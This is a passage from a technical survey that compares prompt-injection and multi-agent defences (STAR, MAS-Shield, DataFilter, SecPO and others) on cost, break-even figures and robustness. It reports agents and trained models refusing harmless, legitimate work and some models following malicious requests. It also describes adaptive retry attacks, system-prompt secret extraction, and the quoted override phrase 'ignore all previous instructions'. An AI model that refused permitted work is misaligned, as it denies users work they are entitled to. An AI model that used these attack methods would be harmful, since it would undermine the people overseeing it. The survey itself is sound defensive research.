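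Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it describes Opus 5.5 as more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In coding and computer use tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

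OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when the attack came directly through the chat, and higher rates when it came through tools and outside content. Agents in a group receive much of their text through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to prompt-injection tests that find no failures.

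A model that resists injected text may still obey a malicious request from whatever it treats as its user, which in a hierarchy of agents can be another agent. If an orchestrator takes in hostile text and passes it on as its own request, the agent below needs to refuse it, and refusing malicious requests is where Opus 5.5 did worst. But an agent that refused too readily would also turn down legitimate work from the orchestrator, as Peigné and colleagues' agents did when their instructions made them suspicious.

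## What each kind of defence costs

Retraining an agent costs money upfront, while a message checker costs money on every task. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many tasks the system handles, but developers also have to consider the effort of setting up a defence and the useful work it blocks.

| Cost | When it arises | Defences it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens and delay | On every task | Message checkers, CaMeL |
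| Training and data | Before deployment | Retrained agents, trained detectors |
| Repeated training | When the base model changes | Retrained agents |
| Engineering and policy writing | At the start, and when tools or tasks change | Software limits |
| Lost useful work | Whenever a defence blocks or spoils a legitimate task | Any defence that is too strict |

### Tokens and delay on every task

Luo and colleagues counted the tokens their five-agent system used per question over three rounds of discussion:

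| Defence | Tokens per question | Added by the defence | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,707 | – | 1.00 |
| Challenger and Inspector | 24,720 | 7,012 | 1.40 |
| STAR | 36,029 | 18,322 | 2.03 |
| ARGUS | 135,630 | 117,922 | 7.66 |

STAR's verifier runs once per agent per round, or 15 times per question. Each run therefore uses about 1,220 tokens, slightly more than the 1,180 an agent uses per reply. ARGUS uses by far the most tokens, although it checks only selected channels. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its complex reasoning, so checking fewer messages saves few tokens if each check is long.

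STAR raised task success by 34 percentage points when attackers acted separately, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. It used about 53,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer, compared with 58,000 for Challenger and Inspector and 870,000 for ARGUS. These figures assume that every question is under attack. If attackers target only 1% of questions and STAR makes no difference to the rest, it uses about 5.3 million extra tokens for each additional right answer.

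The cost of checking grows with the number of agents $N$, the number of rounds $T$ and the message length $\ell$. If a checker reads each message once, its token use is roughly

$$K = N\,T\,(a + k\,\ell)$$

Here $a$ is the fixed length of the checker's instructions and the question, and $k$ is the number of tokens the checker reads and writes per token of the message. Doubling the agents or the rounds doubles the token use. Luo and colleagues also tested STAR with seven agents and four rounds, which requires 28 checks per question. At 1,220 tokens per check, that would be about 34,000 tokens.

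The cost grows faster if the checker rereads the whole discussion each time. In round $t$, it then reads $tN\ell$ tokens for each of the $N$ agents, which adds up to

$$N^2\,\ell\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With five agents, three rounds and 300-token messages, a checker that rereads earlier messages processes 45,000 tokens, compared with 4,500 if it reads only the new ones. *AgentSys* (2026) avoids similar growth by giving its helper agents short extracts instead of the parent agent's whole conversation.

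Delay doesn't always rise in proportion to token use. If STAR's five checks in a round run at the same time, three rounds add the delay of about three calls rather than 15. Defences that generate a lot of text in sequence are slower. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that delay and energy use rose in proportion to the number of output tokens. In its tests, SmoothLLM, which processes each request several times, increased both by more than 400% with Llama 3.1 8B.

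Software limits can also slow agents down if models have to plan and read within them. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent on AgentDojo tasks. Foerster and colleagues report that output for 17 computer-use tasks rose from 13,000 tokens without a defence to 456,000 with CaMeL. The additional model use cost $5.40, or about 32 cents per task. With Fides, another defence that tracks the flow of information, the additional use cost $4.47 per task. The defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, which probably explains part of the increase.

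### When training becomes cheaper than checking

Suppose a developer can either pay once to train the agents or pay for a checker on every task. If training costs $C_{\text{train}}$ and checking adds $c_{\text{check}}$ per task, the two cost the same after

$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{check}}}$$

tasks. Assume that tokens cost $1 per million and training costs $50,000. STAR's 18,322 extra tokens then cost 1.83 cents per question, so

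$$n^* = \frac{50{,}000}{0.018322} \approx 2.7 \text{ million questions}$$

If the developer changes the base model four times a year and retrains each time, training costs $200,000 a year. Training is then cheaper only if the system handles more than about 10.9 million questions a year, or 30,000 a day.

The assumed token price is reasonable for inexpensive models but may be low for others. In the computer-use tests, a checker that combined GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used 8.4 million tokens, which cost $12.97, or $1.54 per million, at the prices Foerster and colleagues used in January 2026. At that rate, the break-even point falls to 1.8 million questions. The price also depends on the share of output tokens, which vendors usually charge more for, and Luo and colleagues don't report STAR's input and output tokens separately.

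The assumed training cost is far above the computing cost of some published runs. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained their 70-billion-parameter model in seven hours on eight H200 graphics processors. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, a later method from some of the same researchers, made training harder by searching for strong attacks against the model as it learned. The table assumes a rental price of $4 per processor-hour:

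| Training run | Processor-hours | Rental cost | Break-even against STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, 8 billion parameters | 4 | $16 | 900 questions |
| Meta-SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | 56 | $224 | 12,000 questions |
| SecPO, 8 billion parameters, new attacks | 288 | $1,152 | 63,000 questions |
| SecPO, 27 billion parameters, saved attacks | 56 | $224 | 12,000 questions |

These figures cover only the final runs, not the salaries, failed experiments and tests that led to them. For SecPO with new attacks, they also exclude calls to commercial models. The method tries 240 attacks on each of 19,157 training examples, or 4.6 million in all. One Gemini model writes nearly all of the attacks and another scores them, which takes about nine million calls. If each call used 2,000 tokens at $1 per million, the calls would cost about $18,000, far more than the processors, and the break-even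 point would be about one million questions. Once salaries are included, $50,000 is not an unreasonable budget for a project of this kind.

The training of GPT-Red, the model OpenAI used to attack GPT-5.6 during training, is at the other extreme. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest documented safety training run for a language model, on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The paper gives no price, but the run must have cost far more than $50,000. OpenAI can spread that cost over all of GPT-5.6's users, but a company protecting five agents of its own can't.

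The break-even formula compares the prices of defences but doesn't account for how well they protect. STAR corrects false arguments in a discussion, while Meta-SecAlign and SecPO train a model to ignore injected instructions, so a company worried about votes gains little from their low training cost. Defences against the same threat can also cost about the same but differ widely in how well they work. On Qwen3.6-27B, three kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 92.6% of the time against Meta-SecAlign's training and 9.2% of the time against SecPO's.

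The formula also assumes that the trained agents cost nothing extra to run, which is true of Meta-SecAlign. A trained detector costs money both before deployment and on every task. To compare one with STAR, the developer would divide the training cost by the difference between their costs per task. If the detector added 0.2 cents per question, a $50,000 training run would pay for itself after 3.1 million questions instead of 2.7 million.

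### Retraining after a model upgrade

A new base model doesn't inherit the changes that a developer made to the old one's weights, so the developer has to repeat the defensive training. Meta-SecAlign also needs new training data, because it uses the base model itself, before any defensive training, to generate both the preferred and the unwanted replies. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model on replies from GPT-5 instead of its own, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 84.5% to 57.7%, and attack success on a test of injected instructions in ordinary text rose from 4.0% to 36.2%.

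Attacks may be easier to reuse. The SecPO researchers saved the attacks they had found against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B in seven hours on eight H200s. Adaptive attacks then succeeded against Qwen 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 10.5% for the Llama model, even though nobody had searched for attacks against Qwen during its training. The researchers have published the saved attacks, so other developers can skip the search, which is the most expensive part of the method. But the saved attacks may become less useful for training as attackers find new ones.

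OpenAI's approach is closer to continuous retraining. Wallace and colleagues write that the company built progressively stronger attack models over six months and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Customers don't have to organise this training, but they can't choose which attacks it covers or when it happens.

Defences that leave the agents unchanged may still need work when a model is upgraded. A new verifier may give different confidence levels, so STAR's threshold of 0.3 could flag too many agents or too few. A detector trained on one model's messages may also do worse on another's. The developer at least needs to repeat the tests after each upgrade. Thorough tests used to be expensive, but SecPO has released an attack program that makes up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases for less than $200 in total, so testing after four upgrades a year would cost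 under $800.

### Checking only where it matters

Selective checking lowers the cost by using expensive checks only for messages that seem to need them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, do this in three stages:

1. The system gives each agent a score for its position in the network and selects roughly the top 30%. The score adds up how many links the agent has, how often it lies on the shortest route between others and how close it is to everyone else.
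2. Three small models, called sentries, each judge the selected agent's output. If all three pass it, the check ends there.
3. If any sentry objects, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote.

In the earlier five-agent tree, agent 2 has the highest score because it connects agents 4 and 5 to the rest. If its output passes, MAS-Shield skips the agents whose messages led to that output. If it fails, MAS-Shield traces the error back through those agents to its source.

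The expected cost of checking one output is approximately

$$C = C_{\text{sentries}} + \eta\, C_{\text{panel}}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of outputs that reach the panel. Suppose a call to a large model costs one unit and a call to a sentry costs 0.1. Three sentries cost 0.3 and a panel of six costs 6. In tests without attacks, the sentries wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless outputs, so the expected cost is $0.3 + 0.12 \times 6 = 1.02$, about a sixth of the cost of always using the panel. The panel also corrected most of the sentries' mistakes, lowering the false positive rate to between 1.9% and 3.1%.

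The main tests of MAS-Shield used six working agents, one of them malicious, and six auditors. Attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 points, and MAS-Shield restored 19.8 of those points (92.5%). On commonsense questions, checking only the selected agents lowered accuracy by at most 0.84 points compared with checking all of them.

Wang and colleagues report that MAS-Shield also cuts auditing overhead by more than 70%, measured as extra running time when there is no attack. MAS-Shield added 13.9% to the running time of an undefended system, while a defence that used majority voting throughout added 48.0%. With malicious agents present, the figures were 25.6% and 46.7%, a cut of only 45%. An attacker can therefore slow the system down by triggering the panel, even if the attack fails. *AgentSys* limits a similar risk by capping how often it cleans up a rejected result and starts again.

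Selective checking can also miss an attacker. If agent 5 in the tree is adversarial, MAS-Shield might never examine it unless agent 2's output fails, because agent 5 has a low score. If the system then counts agent 5's vote directly, checking agent 2 does not remove that vote. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a sophisticated attack may get past all three sentries and never reach the panel.

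### Policies and lost work

Software limits need people to decide what each agent may do, and to revise those decisions when its tools or tasks change. A language model can write the policies instead, but the developer still has to check them. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) found that having a model write the policies added only a few tokens in a system called Progent, but made it about as slow as much more elaborate designs. If setup alone took a month of an engineer's time, at an assumed $15,000, the same money would pay for STAR's checks on about 820,000 questions.

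Failed tasks can easily cost more than the tokens a defence uses. If a defence causes a share $d$ of tasks to fail and each failure costs $v$, the average loss per task is $d \times v$. If each failure wastes $2 worth of someone's time, losing one task in a hundred costs 2 cents per task, slightly more than STAR's checks. Several defences lost far more than one task in a hundred. General warnings made agents refuse harmless requests in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than unprotected agents, and *The Autonomy Tax* found lower completion rates after defensive training.

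Commercial models can also refuse too often. The SecPO paper reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and attributes much of the gap to excessive refusals. SecPO training left Qwen3.6-27B's score on these tasks unchanged at 71.7%.

### Costs that papers rarely report

Most of a system's traffic is harmless, but *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that papers rarely report the overhead a defence adds to it. The paper measured four defences for agents' memories in ordinary conversations. Cleaning the text and checking its origin added no tokens, a model that looked for anomalies added 1.5%, and a model that reordered the retrieved memories added 3.0%. All four together added 4.5%. This is far less than STAR adds, but these defences protect a single agent's memory rather than a discussion among five agents.

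Measurements taken during attacks can also understate how many tokens a defence normally adds. *AttriGuard*'s method should roughly double token use, and it did with Llama 3.3 70B. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, token use stayed close to that of an undefended agent because blocking hostile tool calls early prevented the steps that would have followed, a reduction that doesn't occur when there is no attack.

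Papers often report only some of a defence's costs. Luo and colleagues report token use but not delay, and the efficiency figures for MAS-Shield cover time but not tokens or money. Pan and colleagues describe the training data for AdvEvo-MARL, about 4,000 examples for the attackers and 4,000 mathematics problems for the defenders, but not the hardware, training time or price. Because the method trains several models together, a developer can't estimate its price from the published runs that train only one.

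Published figures for upkeep are even harder to find. Upkeep includes reviewing false alarms, updating policies and collecting new attacks for as long as the system runs. Accuracy scores can also miss some of the damage that upkeep is supposed to catch. *The Price of Safety* found that they don't show how often a defence withholds a memory from an agent, because the agent may still answer a particular question correctly without it.

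## How the defences compare under the same and unfamiliar attacks

Comparing costs is useful only for defences that stop the same attacks. Two studies come closest to testing different classes of defence side by side in groups of agents. Pan and colleagues compared agents trained with AdvEvo-MARL against two prompted checks, Challenger and Inspector. Luo and colleagues compared STAR with other prompted checks and with trained detectors. Neither study includes all three classes (trained agents, prompted checks and trained detectors). The studies also involve different harms, since the attackers try to produce harmful output in the first and to win a vote in the second.

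### Trained agents against Challenger and Inspector

Pan and colleagues used groups of three agents running on Qwen2.5 models. They tried three attacks: giving one agent a malicious character, inserting hostile prompts into messages, and adding hostile content to the user's request (user hijacking). They tested the last two on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming. With one test of the first attack, this makes seven tests in each of three topologies, or 21 in all. The table averages the results of the seven tests for the models with 7 billion parameters.

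| Defence | Attack success: chain | Tree | Complete | Contagion: chain | Tree | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 28.4% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 25.8% | 50.3% |
| Challenger | 13.2% | 22.7% | 22.1% | 14.6% | 23.9% | 41.0% |
| Inspector | 4.8% | 6.3% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 12.7% | 33.0% |
| AdvEvo-MARL | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 27.0% |

The trained agents had a lower attack success rate than Inspector in 19 of the 21 tests, tied in one and did worse in one. With 3-billion-parameter models, they did better in 18 of 21. The tests share agents and hostile prompts, so they aren't independent, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

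Individual results are much less reliable. The largest gap came from user hijacking on AIME in a chain, where 13.33% of attacks succeeded with Inspector and 1.67% with trained agents. AIME has 60 questions, so this is eight successful attacks against one. Inspector did better when hostile messages targeted GPQA in a complete network, where 5.57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.07% for trained agents. The GPQA rates come in steps of about half a percentage point, which implies about 198 questions and a difference of three attacks.

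The published table also seems to contain errors. It gives an attack success rate of 25.58% for undefended agents on one AIME test, but the nearest possible rates with 60 questions are 25% and 26.67%. The paper's text also gives 65.53% as an attack success rate, while in the table that figure is a contagion rate.

Challenger made the 7-billion-parameter agents less safe in four of the 21 tests. For user hijacking on AIME in a complete network, it raised attack success from 28.33% to 38.33%, or from 17 questions to 23. When one agent in a tree had a malicious character, attack success rose from 16.83% to 38.61%. Pan and colleagues don't explain these increases. One possible reason is that Challenger makes agents discuss hostile text, which exposes other agents to more of it, and small models may not recognise it as hostile.

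Contagion was lower with the trained agents than with Inspector in 17 of 21 tests. With the trained agents, however, contagion still exceeded the intended limit of 35% in six of the 42 tests across both model sizes, five of them in a complete network. When one agent in a chain had a malicious character, contagion was much lower with Inspector, at 2.72% compared with 19.14% for the trained agents. Inspector may have corrected that agent's messages before the others could react to them.

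### STAR against trained detectors

Luo and colleagues tested each defence with STAR's five-agent set-up and its limit of three flagged agents per round. The table shows task success, averaged over three models, when the adversarial agents cooperated.

| Defence | Class | General knowledge | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.9% | 25.9% | 18.2% |
| Challenger and Inspector | Training-free | 58.3% | 43.9% | 27.6% |
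| ARGUS | Training-free | 62.5% | 47.1% | 33.4% |
| BlindGuard | Trained detector | 60.6% | 53.1% | 30.9% |
| G-Safeguard | Trained detector | 71.3% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| STAR | Training-free | 80.9% | 72.1% | 55.7% |

STAR had the highest task success in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, question set and attack. G-Safeguard did best in the other three, all on logic questions. It led by no more than two points in two of them, but with GPT-5-Nano and cooperating attackers it scored 52.00% to STAR's 41.00%.

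STAR may do worse on logic because its verifier checks for factual errors, and an argument can use only true statements but reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. G-Safeguard looks for patterns across the agents' messages, so it doesn't depend on following the argument. But this can't be the whole explanation, because STAR beat G-Safeguard on the same questions with GPT-3.5, by 52.50% to 46.75%.

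Cooperation may also make attackers easier for G-Safeguard to spot, because they endorse each other's arguments and send more similar messages. With GPT-5-Nano on logic questions, task success with G-Safeguard rose from 47.25% to 52.00% when the attackers cooperated, while task success with STAR fell from 45.25% to 41.00%. Luo and colleagues tested neither explanation.

The 11-point gap disappeared in a larger group. With seven agents, three of them adversarial, and four rounds of discussion, STAR scored 51.00% and G-Safeguard 50.25%. Surprisingly, STAR gained ten points despite facing an extra attacker. Chance is an unlikely cause, since each score is based on 400 questions and has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The limit of three flagged agents may have contributed. In the smaller group, STAR could flag both attackers and still bar an honest agent from voting, but in the larger one,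 flagging all three attackers used up the limit. The gap is therefore weak evidence that trained detectors are better suited to logic.

The ranking of the other defences depended on the model. On commonsense questions with attackers acting separately, Challenger and Inspector scored 54.00% with GPT-3.5, compared with 26.00% for G-Safeguard. With GPT-5-Nano, G-Safeguard scored higher, at 34.25% compared with 23.25%. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether they used G-Safeguard as its developers had trained it. If they did, they were testing it on unfamiliar models and a smaller group of agents.

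### Unfamiliar attacks

A defence may cope with one kind of change but not another, so it helps to test each kind separately. *TodyComm* (2026), which presents a method for deciding which agents should exchange messages, tests four. The experimenters train the system with few agents and test it with more, train and test it on different question sets, change the timing of the attack, or vary whether attackers push one chosen wrong answer or any wrong answer. The method performed well against both kinds of attacker, while two other ways of designing the network did much worse as attacks became more frequent.

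Some detectors mainly recognise familiar wording. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* tested PromptGuard, a ready-made detector with 86 million parameters, on instructions hidden in tool outputs. When each instruction came with a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions", PromptGuard lowered attack success against GPT-4o from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without the phrase, PromptGuard lowered it only from 34.4% to 33.8%.

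DataFilter did better on new kinds of attack. Its developers trained it on three kinds and tested it on six, using new wording for the familiar ones. Against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, these attacks succeeded between 69% and 95% of the time. With DataFilter, none succeeded more than 4.6% of the time. With PromptArmor, which needs no training, they succeeded between 1.7% and 58.5% of the time, depending on the kind of attack. A training-free defence therefore doesn't necessarily generalise better than a trained one. DataFilter's developers attribute its performance to varied training data and the larger model they built it on.

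Other trained detectors have adapted less well. G-Safeguard, for example, became much less accurate when the attack changed from persuasion to poisoned memory. Training only on harmless conversations avoids this dependence on particular attacks. The low average attack success rate in *SAIGuard* is encouraging because the tests included an attack that changes messages in transit.

STAR's performance hardly changed with how attackers coordinated. In groups of seven, its average task success was 68.9% when attackers acted separately, 68.8% when they followed a fixed plan for colluding and 69.7% when they adapted to one another. But in all three cases the attackers argued for a wrong answer, so the tests don't cover injected instructions.

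Trained models can also refuse unfamiliar text that is harmless. Li and Zhao gave models technical documents containing phrases such as "bypass certificate validation", used in their ordinary sense. Llama 3 refused none of them without defence training, but refused 70.5% after StruQ training and 24.6% after SecAlign training. These rates may be inflated, because one criterion for including a text in the test set was that the base model accepted it and a trained version refused it. The refusals are still consistent with the shortcut described earlier.

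### New models, networks and tasks

DataFilter works about equally well with different models because it cleans the text before the model reads it. Across the same six attacks, the highest attack success rate was 3.4% with GPT-4o and 4.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. Defences that examine agents' replies depend more on the model. G-Safeguard made tool attacks more successful against Claude 3.5 Haiku. STAR improved task success with every model when attackers acted separately, but the average gain was 49 points with GPT-3.5 and 21 with Qwen-Plus, which was already harder to mislead.

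Pan and colleagues' trained agents had a smaller advantage over Inspector in a complete network than in a chain. Attacks succeeded 2.3 times as often with Inspector as with the trained agents in the chain, and 1.4 times as often in the complete network. Pan and colleagues don't report which network they used for training, so it isn't clear which of these two was unfamiliar to the agents.

The trained agents' resistance mostly carried over to new tasks, although their training covered only mathematics. The table averages the message and user-hijacking attacks over all three topologies for the 7-billion-parameter models.

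| Task | No defence | Inspector | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 27.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 27.2% | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 23.6% | 7.4% | 4.8% |

This changed the task more than the attack, because the hostile prompts for all three subjects came from the same pool of 300. Pan and colleagues took both this pool and the harmful requests used in training from public datasets, so the two may overlap.

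DataFilter was trained on single requests but also protected agents that used several tools in sequence. It performs poorly on long user messages, such as those that combine a question with tool descriptions and policies, so its developers advise extracting the short request first. This could be harder in a group of agents, where an orchestrator's request may contain background, results from other agents and several instructions.

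### Agents the defender cannot train

Pan and colleagues trained every working agent in their groups, so their results don't cover a company whose agents work with other firms' agents.

Their test with a malicious character probably doesn't show how trained agents would respond to a hostile agent that another firm built and never trained to be safe. Each group had three agents, so if the agent given the malicious character had always behaved badly, contagion would have been at least 33%. In the complete network, groups of trained 7-billion-parameter agents had a contagion rate of only 2.58%. The agent with the malicious character must therefore have behaved safely most of the time, apparently because it was one of the trained agents. This suggests that training can stop an attacker from making an agent malicious through its role description.

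STAR could still correct such an agent's messages and drop its vote, as long as the company controls message delivery and the vote count.

### Attackers who try again

In these comparisons, the attackers didn't adjust to the defence. Luo and colleagues' cooperating attackers, for example, didn't know about STAR.

A defence's test results can change when an attacker gets even a few extra attempts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested training-free defences on single models that received harmful requests from a user. The fixed test used each of 300 harmful requests from a benchmark once, while the adaptive test allowed a second language model up to ten attempts to obtain the same harmful output.

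The self-reminder defence adds an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Spotlighting marks the user's text as data. The layered defence combines the two and has the model review its reply in a new context before releasing it. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B: fixed | Ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B: fixed | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
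| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The fixed test was a poor guide to choosing a defence. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting performed about equally well in that test, but after ten attempts spotlighting had failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder.

On a sample of 100 requests, the fixed prompts beat the layered defence on Qwen 11 times. An attacker that could retry and read the replies succeeded on 48 requests, and one that could retry but knew only that it had failed succeeded on 41. Most of the increase therefore came from retrying rather than from learning from the replies. Retrying matters for groups of agents because an adversarial member can send a new message in every round.

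More attempts don't guarantee success. If each had an independent 9.7% chance, the attacker would succeed within ten attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.097)^{10} = 0.64$$

The actual rate of 45.0% suggests that the model resists some requests much more strongly than others. Resistance also differs between models. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen succeeded when repeated once against Llama with the same defence.

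Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to save effort by strengthening only the prompts that a classifier considered risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. MAS-Shield also checks selectively, so it too risks missing harmful requests. Because of the classifier's misses, Bayoumi and colleagues applied their defence to every request. However, on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the layered defence raised refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% with Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% with Llama.

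Stronger attackers can defeat defences that look almost perfect in fixed tests. DataFilter's developers tested attacks from a language model that knew the defence and repeatedly revised its attempts, but they left out automated searches for effective strings of text. The table shows attack success on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Strongest of four fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% |
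| Spotlighting | 32.1% | 99% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request after tool output) | 21.8% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% |

DataFilter was still the best of these defences, but it offered little protection, since attacks succeeded 83% of the time. It had done far better against attacks its developers wrote by hand to fool it, none of which succeeded more than 1% of the time. Attacks described as "adaptive" can therefore involve very different levels of effort.

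Agents with DataFilter still completed 76.3% of the users' tasks in this test. If both rates come from the same runs, the agents completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 59% of runs, and in those runs the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that both prompted and trained defences mostly failed against adaptive attackers. Such attackers can exploit embedding-based detectors because these must accept any message close enough to a harmless one. Later training methods have done better against some adaptive attacks, as SecPO did on Qwen3.6-27B.

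### A software filter for secrets

A check in ordinary software can resist an adaptive attacker if its rule is simple enough. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including an access code, into a model's system prompt. Another model tried to extract them, making up to 500 rounds of ten attacks. It kept its most successful prompts, revised them and tried new approaches. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

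The experimenters tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. The output filter was a program that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. The table shows how long each defence lasted before a reply revealed all or nearly all of the protected text.

| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of user input | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
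| Markers around user input | 84 |
| Stated priority of system instructions over user input | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All defences together | None in 500 |
| All except the output filter | None in 500 |

Short tests would have missed most of these failures. When security rules were placed before and after the input, the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 25 rounds, but 0.95 by round 277.

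Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 further attacks on the two configurations that included the output filter. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so the 15,000 may refer to each configuration. They conclude that security must come from application code, because every defence that relied on the model eventually failed.

The last row of the table complicates that conclusion. Without the output filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst score was 0.10. A complete secret counts for 0.30, so no reply contained one. Several model-based defences together therefore kept the secrets for 500 rounds, although they leaked fragments of the instructions or the assistant's assigned name.

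The output filter's perfect score is also partly due to the scoring method. Both the filter and the scoring program look for exact matches with the system prompt, so a reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret could pass the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check for meaning, although the filter would then no longer be fully predictable. They also didn't measure how often the filter blocked harmless replies. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they recommend its product in the paper.

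The result is still useful in the narrow case where a company knows exactly which strings must not leave the system, because a program can look for them however an attacker manipulates the model. In a group of agents, the program would have to check emails and other tool calls as well as the final answer. It wouldn't stop an attacker from persuading agents to vote for D, because that vote contains no forbidden string.

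### Missing controls

Most of the direct comparisons use small or old models. Pan and colleagues' trained agents have at most 7 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test more expensive models. *INFA-Guard* is a partial exception because it includes a much larger Qwen3 model, but it compares detectors rather than retrained agents. The two main comparisons used groups of three to seven agents, so they provide little evidence about teams of dozens.

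The developers of a defence usually compare it with its rivals themselves, and they may know how to get the best only from their own method. DataFilter's developers had to rebuild PromptArmor because no code was available, and they changed its prompt after the original wording caused errors. Pan and colleagues gave Inspector the same small model as the agents it monitored. A stronger model might have caught more attacks, at a higher cost per message. Both choices are reasonable, but each affects how far ahead the new method appears.

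These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of agents interacting. In the user-hijacking test, hostile content arrives in the original request, so a lone agent could fall for it too. To find out whether a defence does anything specific to groups, an experimenter could run the same attack on a group and on one agent, each with and without the defence. Let $a$ be the attack success rate without the defence and $d$ the rate with it. The extra protection in a group is then

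$$E = (a_{\text{group}} - d_{\text{group}}) - (a_{\text{single}} - d_{\text{single}})$$

Suppose a defence lowers the rate from 28% to 7% in a group and from 25% to 5% for a single agent. Then $E = 21 - 20 = 1$ percentage point, so nearly all the benefit would come from making each agent safer by itself. Attacks that need several agents, such as collusion in a vote, have no single-agent version, so the experimenter could instead change which agents communicate and keep everything else the same.

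Comparisons of defences are uncommon. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, of which 42 studied an attack or failure, and only 16 of those 42 also tested a defence. Of the 21 works on attacks that have a single-agent version, six compared the results with a single agent. Of the 36 works on effects that have no single-agent version, 12 varied the relation between agents that they were studying. Some works belong to both groups.

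Many of the evaluations would also be hard to repeat. Only 18 report exactly how many agents they used, and 32 give information about the models. Twenty include full traces, with messages and tool calls, but only one of these reports which events depended on which. Without those dependencies, a trace can show that an attack got past a defence, but not which message or action the defence should have blocked.
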